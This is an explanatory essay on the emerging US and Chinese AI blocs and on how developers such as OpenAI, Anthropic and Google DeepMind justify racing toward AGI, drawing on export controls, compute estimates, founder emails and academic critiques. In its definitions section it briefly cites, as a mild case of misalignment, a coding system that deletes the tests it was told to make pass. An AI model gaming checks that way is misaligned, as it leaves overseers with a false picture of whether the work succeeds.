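# How AI developers justify building AGI in a world of rival blocs

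## What are the rival blocs, and what are AI companies trying to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. An example would be a single system that could work as an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist as well as the people who now do those jobs. Companies define the threshold differently. Most companies trying to build AGI are American or Chinese, and the two countries have been separating the industries that AGI development depends on since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

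The result looks more and more like two blocs. A bloc is a group of states that share technology, supply chains and rules with each other and restrict rivals' access to them. This definition fits both sides loosely, the American side better than the Chinese one, and a good deal still moves between them.

### What the companies are building

Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. It means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system could, for example, outdo both the best chip designers and the best virologists at their own work. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy non-profit, says the word refers to AI so much more capable than people that controlling it would be very difficult, if not impossible (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*).

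The word "superintelligence" recently gained a second meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter would probably qualify. "SI" in US government documents after that date therefore usually means AI in general.

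A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in the summer of 2026. Training and running such models takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can do about as much AI work as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A mild case is a coding system that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, such as writing and checking the training code for the next model. If this speeds up progress, a company with a lead of a few months might pull further ahead, which helps explain why developers care so much about small leads.

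The main developers describe their goals as follows.

| Developer | Home | What it says it is building |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | AGI that benefits everyone, with AGI defined as autonomous systems that beat people at most economically valuable work |
| Anthropic | United States | Safe "powerful AI", which its chief executive describes as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields |
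| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | AGI, developed responsibly for the benefit of humanity |
| Meta | United States | "Personal superintelligence" for each user |
| SpaceX (which absorbed xAI) | United States | AI that helps people understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | China | AGI, pursued through open research |
| Alibaba | China | Artificial superintelligence, with AGI as a stage on the way |
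| Moonshot AI | China | AGI |
| Z.ai | China | AGI |
| Mistral | France | Frontier models that customers can run and control themselves |

Whether an AI company is American or Chinese predicts little about what it is trying to build. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert dialogue from July 2026 whose participants found that Chinese companies talk about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones do. According to the summary, Chinese government policy concentrates on spreading AI through the domestic economy.

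### The split, layer by layer

Frontier AI models depend on advanced chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Factories in Taiwan make them using machines from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet tools that print the finest circuits. Export controls, which are government limits on sales abroad, keep those tools and Nvidia's best chips out of China, at least officially.

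China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, and to get about nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which together give it roughly 100 times Huawei's output. On the same estimates, smuggling in ten times China's own supply of that memory would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

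Still, Huawei's chips now do serious commercial work. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, from a Chinese state-run newspaper, describes the system as already carrying large-scale user traffic. DeepSeek's figures also show that, at its off-peak prices, each Ascend chip brings in about 118 yuan an hour, only some 37% of what an unnamed competing chip earns on the same model, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The company gave no purchase prices or energy costs, so outsiders cannot tell which chip is better value. The figures are for running a finished model, not training a new one.

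The gap is easier to see in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18% of the power but 7% of the compute, which implies that its chips do about 40% as much work per watt. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Horinger is projected to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

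Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. A United Nations scientific panel, which looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers, reported roughly 75% and 15%. All other countries, including those in Europe, share the remaining 10% to 18%, roughly.

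American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Chinese developers have more often released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though Tanner and colleagues note a recent drift towards staged and partial releases. The strongest American models are some months ahead, but Chinese models are used more on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach many companies' models. In the last full week of November 2026, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's rankings processed 11.9 times as much text as the American ones, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. That count leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it is better evidence of what appeals to programmers who shop around than of the whole market.

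American companies, however, lead in revenue and compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American rivals also share resources. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceX. Talent is the least divided between the blocs, as many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China and took their first degrees there.

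Rules are also diverging, and in regulation Europe counts as a third party. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, but they do not need a licence. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but has delayed its requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. China requires companies to file public chatbots with its internet regulator.

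### Rival forums

In the summer of 2026, the United States and China each backed their own international group. The American group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24.

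China's bloc is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

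In mid-June the G7, which does not include China, met in France and invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders. On 6 and 7 July the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and welcomed the new body. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a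 handful of companies."

Each government presents its own group as open. The State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any one country. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Outside experts doubt both Pax Silica and WAICO. Participants in the July dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe said WAICO was more for show than a source of clear commitments. Several also asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Many of its signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models after Washington held up the release of Claude Fable 5.

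The two groups place different obligations on their members. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco that commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) also provides for working groups on subjects including supply chains and security. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign. Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement includes no obligation to withhold technology from anyone, so "bloc" suits the Chinese side less well. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. The United States and China also talk directly. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but in mid-November their planned mechanism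 for warning each other of serious incidents was not yet working.

### What still crosses between the blocs

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The range is wide, as expected for a hidden trade, but even the low end is more than three times the size of Horinger.

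Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, which the rules hardly covered until recently. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

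On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict the renting of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will rent large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for certain advanced computing goods bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore. Singapore had signed the San Francisco declaration the day before.

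Both governments have also loosened some export restrictions. Earlier in 2026 the United States decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than those it had previously allowed, though Chinese customs officers at first turned the shipments away, according to reports cited by TIME. China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

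Software and ideas travel more easily than hardware. Researchers on both sides read each other's papers, and anyone can download an open-weight model in minutes. Some firms outside China now use Chinese models because American ones cost too much or are hard to get, and others use both. DeepSeek's new software for Huawei's chips also runs on Nvidia's.

The companies in the table know a fair amount about each other's work, and several of their leaders have said publicly that it could end very badly. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept developing AI, and one of the reasons they and others in the industry give is that a rival, usually China, would otherwise build AGI first. Trump has similarly argued that regulation would make the United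 States lose its lead.

The fear that a rival will build it first is a strange reason to build something dangerous, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, whichever country made it. The reason holds only if the rival is really on course to build the technology anyway, and if its version would be enough worse to outweigh any danger added by rushing.

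## How did "someone else will build it first" become an argument about China?

The race argument holds that a developer or country should build AGI quickly because someone worse would otherwise build it first. The argument is older than OpenAI, and the first feared rival was Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. That December, they and several researchers announced OpenAI.

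These messages became public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those that came out in court and those OpenAI published in its own defence. They were selected for use in a legal dispute, so they probably leave out a good deal. The lawsuit did not settle what the founders believed. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

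Altman's email has the same two premises as the later argument about China: AGI is coming anyway, and it matters who builds it first. But in 2015 he proposed a different response, a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and he took it for granted that the project would obey and actively support all regulation.

### When the rival was Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google at that time had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that there was "no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a blunter email in February 2016, he told Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. His reason was its "one mind to rule the world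 philosophy", but he gave no evidence that Hassabis had such a philosophy.

The founders soon had the same fear about one of their own. By September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to him that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk ended the talks that afternoon.

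Two months earlier, on 21 July 2017, Musk had forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be "another reason to change course". He was worried about theft, and did not suggest that a Chinese laboratory would get to AGI first by its own research.

As the word "another" in Musk's email implies, China was an extra reason for a change that he, Brockman and Sutskever already wanted. Eight days earlier, Brockman had written in a text message that he and Sutskever shared Musk's new doubts about whether a non-profit was still the right form. Brockman answered Musk's email with a path in three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". In the version that OpenAI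 (2024) published, the next passage is blacked out. The line about a government project shows little more than that the founders expected governments to take over at some point.

By January 2018 Musk was worrying about Google again. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent him a chart of submissions to a leading research conference, which showed Google far ahead with 83 papers. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy thought OpenAI might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance OpenAI published and apply it with far more computing power.

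In his reply of 31 January, Brockman suggested that OpenAI should be willing to lose the race, an idea that later versions of the race argument mostly lack. He wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with its own chips and a massive data centre. But he also wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He called this "better red than dead", after a Cold War slogan used by people who preferred life under communism to nuclear war.

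### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI turned that willingness into a public promise a few weeks later. On 2 April 2018, Altman sent a draft charter to Musk, who had left the board, and Musk replied "Sounds fine". In the published Charter, OpenAI said it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did.

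OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI judged that a careful competitor had a 60% chance of building AGI within 18 months, for example, OpenAI would be expected to give up its own attempt and help. The competitor could then spend longer on safety tests, because OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it.

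However, the promise covers only projects that OpenAI itself judges to be value-aligned and careful, so OpenAI never has to stop if it distrusts all its rivals. In 2018 its founders had just spent three years describing Google's laboratory as a possible dictatorship. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to race, because it commits the company to staying at the cutting edge on the ground that advocating safety from the sidelines would not be enough.

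In a March 2019 draft announcement of its new for-profit arm, OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors then got little or nothing. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows OpenAI's legal form, this promise and the rest of the Charter survived the company's later restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), from April 2026, does not include the promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter because the other efforts need not share OpenAI's values, but it is also vaguer because it specifies no trigger and does not promise that OpenAI will stop competing.

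### Democratic against authoritarian AI

In 2023, competition with China became a standard objection to slowing AI development. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Musk signed it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China.

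Fear of Google could not have been used to argue against regulation in quite the same way as fear of China. An American law could have stopped both Google and OpenAI, so fear of Google was, if anything, a reason to regulate both. But American law does not apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou, and when the feared rival is abroad, any domestic rule can seem to hold back only domestic developers.

Altman put the new version most starkly in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as saying that either the United States and its allies would build AI that spreads the technology's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. As evidence of those governments' intentions, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner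 in AI will rule the world and the Chinese 2030 plan that Musk had forwarded seven years earlier. He warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and could develop new cyberweapons.

The Charter had offered a third option: helping a rival finish safely. Altman's op-ed called for international norms on how to develop and use AI, but its view of who should lead did not allow for a Chinese project that the United States might trust. AGI, which in 2015 was meant to belong to the world, had become a technology in which an American-led coalition should stay ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked out this strategy in more detail.

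Altman asked for strong security to protect the coalition's lead, much more infrastructure such as data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new bodies to set global norms. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Altman was trying to "position the AI sector as a national champion" so that the government would subsidise it, and said every emerging technology sector does this. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noticed that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reports both reactions.

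### DeepSeek's model and Google's principles

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Investors were alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built its models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In OpenAI's submission to the White House that March, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, described R1's reasoning as at best on par with that of several American models. He still considered R1 important as a gauge of the competition, and concluded that the American "lead is not wide and is narrowing".

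Google changed its AI principles on 4 February, two weeks after R1 came out. Since 2018 they had included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, found that Google had removed the list, including the pledge not to build AI for weapons and the pledge on surveillance.

Hassabis explained the new principles in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, written with James Manyika, a senior vice president at the company. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune (2025). They also presented the change as routine, opening the post with Google's habit of reviewing and updating its principles.

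The passage about democracies doesn't name a country, and its argument doesn't depend on anyone being close to AGI. If democracies should lead, and companies that share their values should work with their governments, then a company that refuses all weapons work is weakening its own side. OpenAI's founders had once feared that Hassabis might win the race to AGI. Now he was using the contest between political systems as a reason to drop a limit on his own company.

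### What companies asked for when they invoked China

OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025 is the fullest example of the argument. The White House had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI opened its answer by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It then linked nearly every request it made to China.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it linked the request to China |
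|---|---|
| Federal protection from state AI laws, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government | States can enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers probably have the same material already and are unlikely to respect copyright |
| Help with building data centres and power supply | An authoritarian state can quickly gather energy, data, talent and money |
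| Export rules that open more countries to American AI, and coordinated bans on Huawei's chips | China will press countries that need infrastructure funds to adopt Chinese AI |
| Faster use of AI by the US government | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military |

Every measure in the table would also have helped OpenAI's business. The first two would have removed legal risks, and the others would have lowered its costs or brought in customers. The section on exports uses the language of a sales plan. It calls everyone except China and its few allies the "total addressable market", then identifies the part of that market that would prefer American systems.

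Google made a similar argument in its submission, complaining that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data" needed for training, as Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reports. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time mainly about electricity. It welcomed the government's view that keeping the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy, and praised a federal move to speed up approval of energy projects.

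*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, is the most developed criticism. It calls the pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri finds this view among officials as well as companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, but thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

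According to Abiri, giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows companies down, and the faster country ends up safer overall. He questions whether a lead would last, pointing out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes that regulation slows companies down, arguing that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty. The evidence for this second argument is weaker because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules for industries such as car-making.

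OpenAI and Abiri both use the shrinking gap as evidence. OpenAI argued that the country must not delay because its lead was narrow, while Abiri argued that a lead that disappears within months was not worth giving up safeguards for. They disagree about how much a country gains by being a few months ahead.

### Can a convenient argument be true?

Bade's point about national champions explains why a company would want to talk about China, but it doesn't show whether the company is right. The other side has interests too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), which is sympathetic to OpenAI, mentions a $227 million AI governance industry that could lose its business if the federal government overrode state laws.

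The old emails are some evidence that the fear is sincere. Altman made the race argument in May 2015, when he had no AI product to protect and no regulator to persuade, though he was also courting a rich backer. The exchange of July 2017 is evidence against sincerity, because two founders brought up China within days of deciding, for other reasons, that they wanted a different kind of company. The same people probably believed the argument and also noticed when it was useful.

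A better test is which of the requests people with no money at stake would also make if they took the danger from China seriously. Two of Altman's requests, better cybersecurity and clear export controls, have support from outside the industry. The Center for AI Policy was a non-profit that wanted Congress to require AI to be safe. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), its director agreed with Altman on both but objected that he had not gone far enough.

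The request for protection from state laws is harder to defend on these grounds. As evidence of the burden, OpenAI cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but it did not estimate how many months they would delay American developers if they passed. Without such an estimate, nobody can weigh the delay against what the rules might prevent. The reasoning behind the copyright request is clearer, because a Chinese developer that ignores copyright gains an advantage over an American one that has to respect it. That would justify making sure American companies can get the material, but it doesn't settle whether they should pay for it.

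Fear of China does not always lead companies to ask for more speed. By July 2026, Altman was talking to the White House about tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

The early documents offer little evidence on whether China is trying to build AGI. The 2030 plan described in the article Musk forwarded in 2017 set a goal of leading the world in AI. Altman and OpenAI cited the plan again in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's summary of the article lists the plan's purposes as agriculture, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance, and does not mention AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

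## Why do American AI leaders say democracies must build AGI first, and does the argument hold?

Altman's op-ed of 2024 and Google's post of 2025 both concluded that democracies should lead in AI, but gave only part of the reasoning. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whoever abstains.
2. AGI will bring its owner overwhelming military and economic power.
3. An authoritarian lead in AGI would be much worse than a democratic one.
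4. A careful developer at the frontier can influence how others build and use AGI.

If AGI is coming, brings that much power and would do more harm in authoritarian hands, then democracies should lead, but it doesn't follow that any particular company should help them. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If so, that company's absence would hardly shrink the American lead. To justify building a technology it fears, a company therefore also needs the premise about influence.

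### Who relies on which premise

Amodei relies on all four premises, and OpenAI has used most of them at one time or another. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Altman as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. Altman's op-ed relies on the premise about authoritarian governments, and OpenAI's Charter relies on the one about influence. But the abuses Altman warned of in the op-ed are far less extreme than the global dictatorship Amodei fears.

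Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that human-level AI is probably three to five years away, but his case for democratic leadership does not depend on that forecast.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wants the United States and its allies to lead, but he differs from Amodei on how to achieve it. In an open letter of July 2024, he argued that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because rivals are good at stealing them, and that an open ecosystem would serve the democracies better.

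Musk's reasoning at xAI depends little on competition with China. When he introduced the company in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was not realistic, so he would try to build it well.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei first set out his strategy, which he called "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) before attacking it.

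In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It then uses AI to become militarily superior, while offering AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until accepting the offer suits them better than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

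*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, explains why Amodei thinks so much depends on who leads in AI. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. AI could remove that limit. Amodei describes swarms of armed drones, software that reads a whole country's communications and lists the disloyal, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" that plans its owner's strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second on his list, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies themselves.

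*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) uses a hypothetical "country" of 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre to convey how much power is at stake. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left. A nation without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

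This essay's plan for a coalition is more detailed than the 2024 proposal for an entente. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other, coordinate their safety rules, and spread benefits such as faster approval of new medicines. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

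The groups Washington has assembled include the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, and their membership reflects supply chains more than forms of government. Amodei's plan could admit such countries only if they accepted limits on repression, which would be harder to agree on than a list of chip smugglers.

His comparison with medieval swordsmen also depends on a much wider gap than today's. In an interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. So even if Anthropic got every policy it wants, China would be less than three years behind. The comparison works better if AI research accelerates. At three times today's pace, a one-year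 gap would contain as much progress as three years do now.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei argues that AGI is coming regardless. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that the economic and military rewards are enormous. He also thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement that they stop too.

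This is a convincing case against one country stopping alone. Even Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), a long critique of Amodei's position, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The premise is weaker as a claim about timing. Chhabra believes that Chinese developers have stayed close in large part by training on the outputs of American models, and that the American lead might otherwise be around 18 months. If he is right, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, so they would probably slow down somewhat too.

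Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related objection that a country that races because it thinks its rival inevitably will may help to make that true. The rival's decision depends partly on what it sees others doing. They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will do so no matter what, but they think no country is in that position.

Amodei's view has shifted. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though he thought denying chips to autocracies might allow a slight slowdown. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking the whole industry to slow down and wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still held that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers. That claim is about acting alone, and it is much easier to defend than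 the claim that nobody can slow AGI down.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, complains that people talk about "leading in AI" without specifying what kind of lead they mean. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or repair, that would be serious regardless of which country led the general rankings.

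He also doubts that a better model quickly makes an army stronger. A country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, generate the power, train the engineers and move the drones to where the fighting is. Some of these physical inputs favour China, which has plentiful cheap energy, while others favour the United States, which has more than ten times as many data centres by the estimates Bauschard cites.

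*2028* concedes much of this. In it, Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. If so, a lead of a few months in model intelligence matters less than the race argument usually implies, and a government worried about China should care about getting AI into hospitals and factories as well as training better models.

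Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has the boldest answer to the point about factories. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he expects advanced AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories would multiply rapidly and give the leader more and better weapons. He thinks the leader's economy would far outgrow everyone else's within at most a decade. But this growth would have to start from existing factories and power stations. A decade is also a long time for a follower who is now less than a year behind to catch up, so his scenario works only if the gap widens early and stays wide.

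Cyberattacks are a better example of power that needs no factories. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have used it first, perhaps against American infrastructure. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal, since it may determine whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first. Much of the advantage disappears once defenders have fixed the flaws or a rival has a similar model.

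### Does AGI give a decisive strategic advantage?

The strongest form of the race argument is that AGI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this possibility for most of their paper, then explain why they doubt it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominance through AI may depend on the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose AI improves through numbered levels. People who want to race seem to imagine some level at which the owner can dominate everyone below, including a rival only one level behind. If the size of the gap matters instead, an owner of level-30 AI might dominate a country stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then have to get far ahead, not just reach AGI first.

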